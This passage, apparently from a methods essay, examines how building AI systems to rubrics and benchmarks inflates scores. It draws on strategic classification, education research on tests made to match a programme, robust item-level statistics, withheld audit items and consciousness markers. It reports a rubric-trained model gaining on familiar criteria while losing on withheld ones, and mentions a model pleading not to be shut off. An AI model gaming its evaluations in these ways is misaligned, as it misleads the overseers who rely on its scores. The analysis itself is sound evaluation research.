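Computer scientists have studied the same problem in people who change their behaviour to get a better score from an algorithm. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as a response that raises the true quality, and gaming as one that raises the score but not the quality. In their example, a company screens software engineers partly by how much they contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. Whether they become better engineers depends on which of these diagrams is right:

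- Skill → contributions → score
- Contributions → skill, and contributions → score

Skilled engineers contribute more than unskilled ones in both worlds, so the company cannot tell from the correlation between contributions and skill which world it is in. Contributing more makes engineers more skilled only in the second world. The second diagram also adds a third case to the distinction between reflective items, which are effects of a skill, and formative items, which are parts of it, because practice can cause a skill without being either.

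Miller and colleagues prove that designing scoring rules that lead people to improve requires solving a causal inference problem. Anyone with a dependable method for designing such rules could use it to work out the direction of every arrow in a causal diagram, given only which variables are linked, by solving one design problem per link. Observational data generally cannot supply those directions, though experiments can. Scoring more existing systems may therefore never reveal whether building a system to satisfy an item also improves the construct the framework is meant to measure. Someone has to raise a system's score on the item and check whether an independent measure of the construct changes.

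The people being scored may run some of these experiments without being asked. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who learns which features affect the outcome from how people respond to the scoring rule. A team can do something similar if it kept old versions of its system and can score them on a measure it did not tune to.

Building a system to satisfy reflective items can improve the quality itself instead of merely gaming the score. Exam answers are effects of knowledge, yet exams get students to study, because studying is often the easiest reliable way to produce good answers. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the score depends only on an effect of the quality, and people still improve, provided that changing the effect together with its underlying cause is easier than changing the effect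 alone. Similarly, re-ranking search results with a language model can improve them by human judgement as well as by an automated judge's score. Whether the quality improves depends on the methods a team would choose, and teams under pressure tend to choose easy ones.

Combining several items can change which way of raising the score takes the least effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, imagine a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of preparing to cheat on the test adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, an hour of preparing to cheat earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns 2. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of either kind of cheating earns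 3, so a student who wants the best grade will study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition compares an hour of studying with the time needed to earn the same marks by cheating and copying. Matching that hour takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in all, so studying is faster and some weighting of the two marks will reward it. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, cheating and copying would match it in 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of an hour. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then induce the student to spend any time studying. They also prove that if some such scheme can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

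A rubric writer can therefore aim for a set of items where each shortcut helps with one item and the real quality helps with many. This protection fails if one shortcut works on every item. If one form of cheating added 3 points to both marks, it would match an hour of study in 40 minutes, and students would do better to cheat however the marks were weighted. Long replies that mention everything may be such a shortcut for rubrics, as the results of Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. The model also assumes that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort adds to each mark, but someone writing a new rubric seldom knows this.

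### When an evaluation remakes its target

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that evaluation can change the construct it is meant to measure. Researchers choose a benchmark to represent a capability, developers build systems that do well on it, and the field gradually comes to define the capability as whatever the benchmark can detect. Kalaitzidis calls this loop circularity and distinguishes it from Goodhart's law, which assumes that the target stays fixed while the measure drifts away from it. Circularity in this sense is broader than the fault in reasoning described earlier.

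The loop turns reflective items into formative ones by redefining the quality. If everyone who builds medical chatbots comes to use "clinical skill" to mean the twelve items in the rubric, a chatbot that satisfies those items has clinical skill by definition. The rubric then looks perfectly valid, although patients still need clinical skill in the old sense.

Kalaitzidis's remedy is an audit that starts from the claimed capability. As a worked example, Kalaitzidis applies it to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that learn autonomously.

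1. State the capability. Here it is learning from interaction with the world without people managing the training.
2. Identify the theories that say what the capability requires. The proposal appeals to several, including cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, in which learning means correcting errors in real time as the environment responds.
3. Derive what the system and its surroundings must have. Cybernetic learning needs a working loop from the system's actions to the environment and back.
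4. Check whether the proposed tests can tell a system with that mechanism from one without it. The proposal would count how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis argues that a system without the loop could do well on both, and would instead cut the feedback and measure whether learning changes.

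The rule for the last step is that a benchmark fails if a system without the mechanism can pass it, or if the benchmark cannot single out a system that has the mechanism.

Much depends on the second step, and a critic could object to it on the grounds that citing a tradition for inspiration does not commit anyone to its definition of learning. Kalaitzidis replies that a simplification must keep whatever the cited tradition treats as essential. But the audit finds the traditions partly incompatible, and some of them deny that competence can be separated from its setting, so probably no single system could satisfy them all. Kalaitzidis regards such disagreements as findings because they expose competing ideas of what the capability is. He leaves it to later experiments to establish whether the candidate tests the audit produces work.

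### Mechanism or reliable performance

Taken literally, the rule would reject every fixed benchmark, because a system that had stored all the answers could pass the benchmark. The rule is too strict in the same way as the strict reading of the causal account. A workable version would be based on how likely a system without the mechanism is to pass, which decoy systems can help estimate.

Whether mechanism should matter depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues separate claims about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, from claims about a directly measurable criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. Someone who only needs correct answers to those questions has little reason to care how the system gets them. Likewise, a pharmacy that wants software to catch dangerous drug combinations can accept any method that catches them.

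But the pharmacy needs this to keep happening in cases nobody tested. Anyone who knew that Hagmann and Riezler's patent-search network worked by reading citations could have predicted that it would fail without them. Knowing how a system works is valuable here because it helps predict how well the system will perform under new conditions. Testing under a wide enough range of conditions can partly serve the same purpose.

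Kalaitzidis comes close to accepting this, holding that people should reject the method if ordinary benchmarks predict relevant behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests designed to detect mechanism. That test is fair, but it treats mechanism as a means to better prediction. It would not settle claims about the inner process itself, which could remain open even if behaviour were predicted perfectly.

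### The gaming problem for markers of consciousness

Consciousness is the hardest case of this kind, because the question is whether any experience accompanies the behaviour. Animal researchers look for markers of sentience, the capacity to feel. An animal in pain may tend its wounds, or give up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus once the stimulus becomes severe. In a 2023 essay on York University's news site, YFile, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch compare these markers to the symptoms of a disease, which makes them reflective items.

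According to the argument known as the gaming problem, markers of feeling lose their value as evidence when a system draws on human-generated data to imitate them. A language model's plea not to be switched off is weak evidence of fear, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because its training data are full of descriptions of fear that people find believable. The problem also arises with nonverbal behavior. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors. It registers pressure and displays the facial expression that a person in pain would typically make, but it has none of what makes that expression a marker of pain in people.

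Octopuses don't raise this worry. Andrews and Birch write that when animals show a long and varied list of markers, the best explanation is that they are sentient, "not that they knew the list". This is in effect a dependence audit, and the octopus passes because none of the four routes connects it to the criteria.

Some researchers recommend assessing AI systems by deep features of their architecture, such as the kinds of computation they perform, rather than by behaviour, because they think a system is not in a position to game those features. This is a good reply to the worry about imitation through training data, since a system that learns to imitate people from text does not acquire a human-like architecture by doing so. It is a weaker reply to the worry about engineers, who can read the list of features and build them in deliberately. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Patrick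 Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, 2023) draws 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories and finds no obvious technical barrier to building systems that satisfy them. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, adds that engineers could assemble a system in which each component satisfies a different indicator, without giving us reason to think the components together make up one conscious subject.

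Making the indicators harder to satisfy has its own drawback. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a dilemma raised by the philosopher Henry Shevlin. A theory of consciousness that refers to the details of human cognition may exclude AI systems merely because they are built differently, while a theory stated abstractly may be trivial to satisfy. Numerical measures of a system's internal activity can also mislead. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) adapts a measure of how complex a system's response to a disturbance is, and warns that noise and simple failure can inflate it.

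Developers may also want a low score. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) notes that they can build systems to fail tests of consciousness as well as to pass them. When a system was built to satisfy a framework, a low score is usually informative because the developers were trying for a high one. That reasoning does not hold if they would prefer their product to seem unconscious.

*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) concedes that nobody has fully solved the gaming problem. It proposes to reduce the problem by requiring evidence that agrees across five dimensions, since imitating one does not automatically produce the others. Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example shows that this should help if each imitation succeeds on only one dimension. But human writing describes many signs of consciousness together, so a model trained on it may learn to imitate several at once, and an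 engineer who knows the five dimensions can target them all.

Copying a behavioural marker differs from building an architectural one. The robotic patient's grimace imitates pain behaviour, but an engineer who builds a global workspace, a shared channel that makes information available to many specialised processes, has built a real one. Global workspace theory holds that this kind of sharing makes information conscious. If the theory is right, the indicator is formative, and the engineer has built part of what consciousness is. If it is wrong, the workspace is only a feature of the program's design. The system satisfies the indicator either way, so its score cannot help decide between the theories.

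Evidence for the theories has to come from elsewhere. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that there is no confirmed case of a conscious AI to calibrate behavioural indicators against. Andrews and Birch suggest studying animals such as octopuses, crabs and bees, in which sentience may have evolved separately from our own. Architectural features that all these animals share would be good candidates for what sentience requires. But an AI system could have all of those features and still lack a requirement that the comparison missed, just as a website can satisfy an incomplete accessibility checklist.

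## Estimating how much of the score comes from building to the test

A dependence audit shows which items a team targeted, but not how many points the team gained by targeting them. Education researchers have spent decades estimating a similar effect in their trials, because someone who designs a new way of teaching often also chooses the test used to evaluate it, and may choose one that covers exactly what the new lessons covered.

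### Measures inherent to the treatment

Slavin and Madden, in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, call a test treatment-inherent if it covers content taught only to the experimental group, and treatment-independent if it covers content that both groups studied equally. If pupils who study Latin beat other pupils by 2 standard deviations on a Latin test but do no better on a test of English vocabulary, the first result shows only that Latin lessons teach Latin. Averaging the two results would give a gain of 1 standard deviation, which would badly mislead a school that wants to improve English vocabulary.

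Slavin and Madden measured how much the choice of test matters. They selected trials with at least one treatment-inherent test from those the What Works Clearinghouse had accepted by February 2008. The Clearinghouse is a US government-supported service that reviews evidence on teaching programmes. Slavin and Madden compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups.

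| Subject | Trials | Average effect on treatment-inherent tests | Average effect on treatment-independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 | +0.45 | −0.03 |
| Beginning reading | 10 | +0.51 | +0.06 |

Differences between trials do not explain the gap. Five trials in each subject used both kinds of test, and the averages in those trials were almost the same as in the table. In three of the five mathematics trials, the results from the two kinds of test were in opposite directions.

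The Clearinghouse averaged both kinds of result into its ratings. Saxon Math, a mathematics programme, earned the top rating, "positive effects", because of one randomized trial that used a test the experimenter had written to match the programme, although several other studies had used conventional tests and found effects near zero.

A 2001 trial by Mitchell and Fox shows that the result also depends on the comparison group. One group of young children used Daisy Quest, software that teaches them to recognise the separate sounds in words. A second group used mathematics and drawing software, and a teacher taught a third group the same sounds without computers. On tests specific to what Daisy Quest covers, the Daisy Quest group scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mathematics and drawing group, but 0.46 below the group taught by a teacher.

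The same tests were treatment-inherent in the first comparison and treatment-independent in the second, so a reviewer has to classify the comparison as well as the test. The +0.85 came from a comparison with no instruction and the −0.46 from a comparison with a teacher, so the second figure does not correct the first. But a school that saw only the +0.85 might have replaced a teacher with something less effective. A team that compares its rubric-built chatbot with chatbots whose makers never saw the rubric is making the first kind of comparison, as was the team behind the AI audiologist. To make the second kind, a team would need a rival chatbot that someone else had built to the same rubric.

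### Rules for classifying a measure

Slavin and Madden classified the tests using four rules from the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a separate series of reviews that excludes treatment-inherent measures. These rules are easy to adapt to comparisons between AI systems.

| Rule for a teaching trial | Counterpart for two AI systems |
|---|---|
| If teachers taught a skill only to the experimental group, every measure of that skill is inherent. | If the makers of only one system targeted a behaviour, every item that scores it is inherent. |
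| Otherwise, a test that neither the developer nor the experimenter made is independent. | Otherwise, an outside benchmark is independent. |
| A test that the developer or experimenter made is independent only if both groups studied the same content and differed in teaching method. | The team's own rubric is a fair test only if both systems' makers built to it and differed in how they did so. |
| If the programme gives extensive practice with an unusual answer format that the control group never sees, measures in that format are inherent. | If a team tuned its system on an unusual format, such as scripted consultations by text, tests in that format are inherent. |

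The first rule overrides the second, so even a standardized test can be treatment-inherent. If a programme teaches algebra to sixth graders a year early, a standard algebra test is treatment-inherent until the control group has studied algebra too. Similarly, a well-known public benchmark is not an independent measure for a team that tuned its system on the behaviours the benchmark scores.

Leaders of the Clearinghouse defended their practice by arguing that tests vary in how closely they align with a programme, and that nobody can draw a clear line where alignment becomes too close. Slavin and Madden reply that their rules are usually easy to apply, and that independent reviewers can discuss the hard cases. The Clearinghouse was right that alignment comes in degrees, since a test may share a programme's topics, its vocabulary or its actual questions. This is a good reason to distrust a yes-or-no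 label, but it doesn't justify averaging the results. Reviewers who can't decide whether a test is too closely aligned can still report each measure separately, which Slavin and Madden recommend as a fallback.

An independent test can also understate what a programme achieved. Slavin and Madden imagine biology classes that repeat famous experiments, such as Pasteur's on spontaneous generation. A general science test might miss something valuable these pupils learned. A chatbot much improved at explaining medicines to patients might likewise score no higher on a medical licensing exam. A null result on an independent test is strong evidence only if the test covers what the team was trying to improve.

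### Larger reviews

Slavin and Madden had only 17 trials and did the classifying themselves, but larger reviews found the same pattern. According to HuffPost, Marta Pellegrini of the University of Florence analysed every reading and mathematics study that the Clearinghouse had accepted for review. The average effect was +0.52 on tests made by researchers or developers and +0.19 on independent tests.

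*Making Sense of Effect Sizes* (Wolf and Harbatkin, 2023) found larger effects on measures made by people with a potential stake in the programme than on measures made by others. The review covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to a summary by EdCentral. Differences in study quality, samples or how faithfully schools carried out the programme did not explain the gap. Gilbert and Soland (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* that the gap within the same study was between 0.24 and 0.32 standard deviations.

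Wolf and Harbatkin conclude that the two kinds of measure seem to capture constructs that overlap very little. If so, a gain on a team's own test is poor evidence of a gain in the broader quality that schools care about. The gap would also not be pure inflation, because pupils may really have learned the narrower thing that the team's test measures.

These figures can't be assumed to hold for AI systems. A developer can run a chatbot against the same rubric thousands of times and adjust it after each run, which no teacher can do with a child, so the gap could be much larger. The methods for estimating the gap are more useful here than the estimates.

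### A model of item-specific effects

A team may not have a second test for comparison. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used* (Halpin and Gilbert, 2024) shows how to look for teaching to the test within a single test. A real gain in the construct should raise scores on all the items in a predictable pattern, whereas teaching to certain items should raise scores on those items more than expected from that pattern.

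Let X_i be the score on item i and θ the construct, such as clinical skill. In the simplest version of the model, the average score on an item rises in a straight line with the construct:

E[X_i | θ] = a_i θ + b_i

Here E means "the average of", a_i is how strongly the item responds to the construct, and b_i is how easy the item is. Now let T be 1 for a system built to the framework and 0 for an otherwise identical system that was not. If building to the framework affects the items only by changing the construct, then

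E[X_i | T] = a_i E[θ | T] + b_i

Subtracting the average for T = 0 from the average for T = 1 removes b_i and leaves a_i δ, where δ is the gain in the construct. Dividing by a_i leaves δ, so every item should give the same estimate of the gain.

If building to the framework also raises some items directly, the equation needs another term:

E[X_i | T] = a_i E[θ | T] + b_i + c_i T

The two systems now differ by a_i δ + c_i on item i, where c_i is the item-specific effect. Dividing by a_i gives δ + c_i / a_i. For the chatbot that ends every reply with "see a doctor if this gets worse", c_i is large on one item even if δ is zero. By definition, only δ carries over to other measures of the same construct.

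Psychometricians call effects such as c_i differential item functioning, and usually study them to find questions that are unfair to people of a particular sex or race. Halpin and Gilbert apply the same mathematics to a randomly assigned treatment. Random assignment ensures that the treatment is the only systematic difference between the two groups. For AI systems, the closest equivalent is an ablation in which a team runs the same underlying model with and without the instructions or training derived from the framework.

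A trial has many pupils in each group, but a team comparing two chatbots has only two systems, however many conversations it collects. Its results apply only to those two chatbots, unless the team repeats the building process several times. The model also assumes that the items are reflective, so it would wrongly treat a formative improvement, such as adding keyboard controls to a website, as an item-specific effect.

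### The plain average and the robust estimate

Each item's gain, after division by a_i, is an estimate of δ that may be off by c_i / a_i. The plain estimate is the average over all the items, which corresponds to what most studies report. Halpin and Gilbert compare it with a robust estimate that reduces the influence of items with unusual gains:

1. Start with a provisional value for the gain.
2. Give each item a weight that falls as its gain gets further from that value. If u is the distance and k is a cut-off, the weight is (1 − (u/k)²)² up to the cut-off and 0 beyond it. They set k at about two standard errors, so an item loses all its weight when its distance is more than chance would normally produce.
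3. Calculate the weighted average, use it as the new provisional value, and repeat until the value stops changing.

If the plain and robust estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the reported gain depends on which items happened to be in the test.

Halpin (2024) proves in *Differential Test Functioning via Robust Scaling* that, with enough data, the robust estimate converges to the most common item gain. That gain equals the true gain in the construct whenever fewer than half of the items have item-specific effects. If those effects all differ in size, two unaffected items are enough in theory, because no other gain occurs twice. In practice, this would take a very large sample.

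An invented example shows what happens as a team targets more items. A rubric has ten items that respond equally to the construct. Building to the rubric raises the construct by 0.2 standard deviations and each targeted item by an extra 1.0. The example uses the median instead of the robust estimate because the median also ignores a minority of unusual items and is easy to calculate by hand.

| Items targeted | Mean gain | Median gain | Mean minus median | Mean gain on untargeted items |
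|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | No such items |

With four targeted items, the median recovers the true gain of 0.2, and the difference of 0.4 between the mean and the median is exactly the inflation in the mean. With seven, the median is 1.2 because most of the items are now inflated. The difference becomes negative, which wrongly suggests that the mean of 0.9 understates the gain, when it is more than four times the true value. Halpin and Gilbert found the same reversal in simulations of a 16-item test, and they caution against interpreting the direction of the difference without other reasons to think that most items are unaffected.

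A difference of zero can also mislead. It occurs when no items are targeted, but also when exactly five are, because the mean and median are then wrong by the same amount. Halpin lists this among the possible explanations for a null result. The robust estimate also becomes unstable when five items are targeted. In simulations, it was close to the true value in some samples and close to the inflated value in others.

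When all ten items are targeted, they agree perfectly and no calculation based on them can recover the 0.2. A real gain of 1.2 with no item-specific effects would produce the same scores. A reviewer can distinguish the two cases only with items that the team did not target.

### Why the audit's labels matter

In the table, the gain on untargeted items is correct in every row that has such items, including the row where the robust estimate fails. A reviewer with a good dependence audit can therefore compare targeted and untargeted items without assuming that most items are clean. In Halpin's simulations, the test was considerably more powerful when he supplied the true list of affected items than when the method had to infer it.

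Statistics cannot fully replace the audit. Halpin points out in workshop slides (*Part 3*) that to test one item for an item-specific effect, an analyst has to assume that some other items have none, and calls this a logical circularity.

The same pattern of gains can also have opposite explanations. Suppose scores rise a lot on four items and not at all on the other twelve. The team may have coached its system on the four, or the system may really have improved, but in ways too remote from the other twelve to affect those scores. Halpin and Gilbert simulated both situations, and their estimates behaved much the same in each. Records of how the team built the system could show which explanation is correct.

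An item can show an extreme effect even if nobody targeted it. Gilbert and Soland describe a vocabulary test for first graders in which the average effect was about 0.5 standard deviations, but the effect on one word, "settle", was over 3. The programme reportedly did not teach that word directly.

### The test on real data

The documentation for robustDIF, Halpin's software for this method, includes an example from a trial of My Math Academy, an app that teaches mathematics through games. The trial had 505 pupils in classes that used the app and 481 in classes that did not. On the 38-question final test, the plain estimate of the app's effect was 0.24 standard deviations, and the robust estimate was 0.10. The difference of 0.14 was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

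Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero, since their standard errors were 0.31 and 0.28. The difference between them could still be significant because both came from the same pupils' answers, so much of the chance error cancelled out. The trial is better evidence that the result depends on the choice of questions than that the app works. The documentation's commentary attributes the higher plain estimate to two questions, but the printed results flag different ones, so the higher estimate can't safely be blamed on any particular type of question.

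Gilbert and Soland classify this test as independently developed because the questions came from an outside company's bank. But the researchers chose those questions partly because they matched the app's learning objectives. A team evaluating a chatbot would have the same problem if it picked the 50 most relevant questions from a public benchmark, because the team would still be selecting the questions itself, even though others wrote them.

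The correction sometimes changes little. Halpin applied the method to a physics test that 360 women and 371 men took at the start of a university course. Some questions favoured men more than others, but allowing for this only reduced the men's lead from 1.00 standard deviations (the plain estimate) to 0.88 (the robust estimate).

The test also needs more data than most evaluations of AI systems collect. In Halpin's simulations with 20 items, where affected items were off by half a standard deviation, the test needed about 350 people in each group to detect the distortion reliably. Detecting smaller distortions would require more people. A study with 50 or 60 conversations could easily miss a serious problem, so a team running one should rely on the audit's labels and on withheld items.

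### Why estimates of the item effect disagree

Researchers have also used these methods to explain why effects are larger on researchers' own tests than on independent ones, but their estimates differ widely. Halpin's summary of the project, *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, attributes 68 percent of the gap to item-specific effects. Gilbert and Soland's 2026 analysis explains only about 15 percent, although an earlier version, from 2024, explained more than a third.

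| Analysis | Effects analysed | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpin and Gilbert (2024) | 34 | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.16 | About half |
| Gilbert and Soland (2024) | 45 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 38% |
| Gilbert and Soland (2026) | 54 | 0.14 | 0.12 | About 15% |
| Halpin's summary | Not stated | 0.25 | Not stated | 68% |

The analyses disagree partly because they adjust for different things. Halpin and Gilbert adjust for the difference between the plain and robust estimates, which is how far unusual items pull the average. Gilbert and Soland's 2026 analysis adjusts for the standard deviation of the item gains. Gains can vary a lot without moving the average, for instance if half the items gain an extra 0.5 and the other half lose 0.5. Variation is therefore a weaker indicator of inflation and should explain less.

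Halpin and Gilbert's figure may also be too high because they try to explain the plain estimate using the distance between it and the robust estimate. Two quantities that share a component tend to move together, so some of the apparent explanation may come from the calculation itself.

The samples also differ. The unadjusted gap fell from 0.30 to 0.14 as the collection of trials grew and changed, so the percentages are shares of different totals. All the estimates are imprecise. Halpin and Gilbert had only 11 independently developed measures, five of them from one study. In both collections, few trials had item-level data for both kinds of test, so the analyses mostly compare different programmes in different places. Halpin does not explain in his summary how he calculated the 68 percent, and the figures in the 2024 paper imply about 50 percent.

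Neither approach can detect an advantage that is equal on every item. In the ten-item example, as the number of targeted items rises from four to seven to ten, the inflation in the mean rises from 0.4 to 0.7 to 1.0, but the standard deviation of the gains falls from 0.49 to 0.46 to zero. A researcher's test in which every question closely matched the lessons would show a large effect and no unusual items. The 15 percent therefore estimates only how much uneven item gains account for, and some of the remaining 85 percent may also come from building the test around the programme.

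Gilbert and Soland found that gains varied more from item to item on researchers' own tests than on independent tests, with average standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.10. They suggest that researchers try to choose items that suit the programme but can't always predict which ones will. AI developers who see their scores on every item after every run can instead keep working on the items that lag behind, which would make the gains more even and the inflation harder to detect.

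### Withheld items

A team that is still designing its framework can avoid most of these problems by withholding items. For the patient-advice chatbot, the procedure might go like this:

1. Write 24 items instead of 12.
2. Have someone outside the team select 12 at random and keep them secret.
3. Build the chatbot using only the other 12.
4. Score the chatbot, along with a version built without the rubric, on all 24 items.
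5. Compare the gain on the targeted items with the gain on the withheld ones.

Selecting the withheld items at random should make them, on average, as difficult as the targeted items and as responsive to clinical skill, so a difference in gains between the two sets is probably due to the targeting. If a team chose which items to withhold, it might target the ones it found easiest to build to.

Suppose the average gain is 1.2 standard deviations on the targeted items and 0.2 on the withheld items. Then 1.0 of the 1.2, or 83 percent, comes from building to the targeted items. With only 12 items in each group, this figure would be rough, and the team should report a margin of error that accounts for variation between items as well as between conversations.

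The comparison can still underestimate the inflation, because a shortcut that works on all 24 items, such as writing long replies that mention everything, also raises scores on the withheld items. Ceiling effects can distort the comparison in either direction, because an item where the baseline version already scores 4.8 out of 5 has almost no room to improve.

The withheld items also become less useful as a check if the team sees the results, changes the chatbot and scores it on them again, because the team is then using those items to tune the chatbot. A team that expects several rounds of development needs a fresh set of withheld items for each round, or an outsider who reports the results only once, at the end.

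School systems face this problem continually because they reuse the same kind of test every year. Teachers learn what tends to come up and how the questions are usually phrased, so scores can rise faster than knowledge. A common check is to compare the gains with those on a separate test that nobody coaches for. But that test may cover different content, and pupils may not try as hard on it, so the comparison is ambiguous.

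In 2010, Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed self-monitoring assessments, in which some questions on the main test are audit items. These cover the same knowledge as the other questions but avoid the predictable features that coaching exploits. Pupils answer both kinds of question in one sitting, so differences in effort between two tests cannot explain a gap in scores. If scores on the familiar questions rise over the years while scores on the audit items stay flat, the gains are probably inflated.

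The idea suits AI benchmarks that developers use repeatedly. A benchmark's owner could publish most of the items, hold back a changing set of audit items, and report both scores for each system. The audit items would need to require the same skill as the published ones but differ in the features that developers can exploit, such as a fixed format or a preference for exhaustive answers.

### Models trained on rubric scores

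Item-specific effects are likely to be especially large when a language model is trained to score well on a rubric. The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gained 5.5 points on criteria that resembled its training rubrics and lost 28.1 points on withheld criteria.

A percentage like the 83 percent above makes no sense for this result because the withheld score fell, so reporting both changes side by side is clearer. The two sets of criteria were also not random halves of a single pool and may reward different behaviours. Some of the 33.6-point difference may therefore reflect the behaviours each set rewards rather than how closely each set resembles the training rubrics.

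The withheld criteria were also not a fully independent measure, because an automated judge applied them. Physicians who had seen neither set of criteria could provide a more independent one by choosing between the original and trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote each.

Developers can also use withheld items to decide when to stop training. They can save a copy of the model at regular intervals and score each copy on the training rubric and on the withheld items. While both scores are rising, training may be improving the model on the construct. If the training score keeps rising after the withheld score levels off or starts to fall, the extra points are probably specific to the training items, and an earlier copy may be the better system. Developers would then need a second withheld set to evaluate the chosen copy, because they used the first to select it.

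## Rating by the researchers who built the system

Every method in the previous section starts from scores on individual items. For a new framework, the people who wrote the items or built the system usually assign these scores. This is called researcher-rated assessment. It is often the best option early in a project, because nobody else knows the framework well enough to notice its flaws.

Rating by the researchers who built the system is mainly useful for finding faults in the framework and the test materials. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether language models warn managers that a correlation may not be causal. When the prompts asked for practical advice, only 35 of 240 replies included a specific warning. Reading the outputs, Okumura noticed that 34 of the 35 came from one of the six scenarios. That scenario asked how to judge the evidence, while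 the other five asked for help with a recommendation. An outside rater who saw only individual replies would probably have missed this.

Researchers can also use early ratings to revise the anchors, which are the descriptions of what earns each score. If a transcript seems to fit both level 2 and level 3, the wording of those anchors needs to be clearer. Early rating also takes little effort, so researchers can use it to decide whether a larger study is worthwhile.

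But researcher rating cannot show that anyone else would give the system the same score, or that the score tracks the construct.

### The Autonomous Agency Scale

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) proposes a way to measure how far an AI system acts on its own initiative. The scale has seven dimensions, including social agency, creative agency and goal formation, each scored from 0 (dormant) to 5 (sovereign). The first version gave one score per dimension, which mixed up what a system does during a task with what it does when left alone. The current version gives two scores, "Active" for when a user is engaged with the system and "Ambient" for when it is idle.

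Presgraves alone rated six systems. One was Airi, a companion system that he had developed himself.

| System | Evidence | Active average | Ambient average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | About eleven months of interaction | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | Documents and product behaviour, May 2026 | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Same | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | Same | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Apple Siri | Same | 1.71 | 0.29 |
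| ChatGPT | Same | 1.57 | 0.86 |

There are four separate reasons to doubt Airi's lead, and they need different remedies.

One reason to doubt the researchers' ratings is that the scale and the system share an origin. Presgraves acknowledges that he developed the scale alongside the systems it was first meant to score. Airi has a background thought engine, contacts people on its own initiative and publishes creative work autonomously. The scale's sub-dimensions include background processing, proactive outreach and publishing autonomy. Without dated records showing otherwise, a dependence audit would count these sub-dimensions as targeted. A second rater using the same scale would not remove this doubt.

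The rater's stake in the result matters most where the rubric leaves room for judgement. The scale gives activity that follows a schedule only level 2, but it makes an exception for a timer that merely allocates computing time while the system's internal state determines what it does. Airi wakes on a timer, and Presgraves judged that this timer qualifies for the exception. He also states that a rater who rejected this distinction would cap the affected Ambient scores at level 2. If that applied to all six dimensions where Airi scored 4, its Ambient average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's 1.86.

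Presgraves also had more evidence about Airi than about the other systems. Each system received the highest level that the available evidence supported, so extra evidence could easily raise a score but would seldom lower it. Over eleven months of interaction, Airi had many more chances to do something impressive than the other systems, which were scored from documents. The evidence on those systems stopped in May, but on 16 July Presgraves raised one of Airi's Ambient scores from 3 to 4 because of features released in June. Without that change, Airi, the only system to score higher when idle than when engaged, would have averaged 3.71 in both states. Scoring Airi again from its public documents alone would show roughly how much the extra evidence contributed.

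Finally, only one person rated the systems, so nobody knows how much the scores depend on that person's reading of the rubric. Airi leads Manus by 1.28 levels in the Active band, so a rater who scored Airi one level lower and Manus one level higher on every dimension would reverse their order.

### What the author did well

Presgraves discloses nearly all of this. The paper names the conflict of interest, calls the scores provisional and recommends treating the scale as a descriptive framework until someone has derived its dimensions from earlier theory and applied them to unrelated systems. For every score, Presgraves quotes the test the system met and records why it did not earn the next level, so a critic can dispute a particular judgement instead of the whole result.

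The scale also includes a test that Airi could have failed. To earn level 4 in the Ambient band, a system must stay active after someone removes every user prompt, scheduled task and outside event. If it then does nothing, it can get at most level 3, however sophisticated its behaviour during tasks. The three task agents failed because everything they did while idle came from schedules. An outsider with access to Airi could repeat the test by disabling its triggers and recording what it does.

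The weak point is deciding what counts as a trigger, since Airi's timer keeps running during the test. Suppose a programmer wrote a short script that ran a language model every hour, gave it its saved notes and told it to do whatever it liked. The model's output would be hard to predict from the timer and would depend on a stored internal state, so the system might also qualify for level 4. Whether that result would be fair depends on what Presgraves means by self-direction, and testing such a script would help clarify the definition.

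### Agreement is not validity

The usual response to doubts about a single rater is to add a second and report how well the two agree. Plain percentages can mislead, because raters who use one score most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall mix of scores but assigned them at random.

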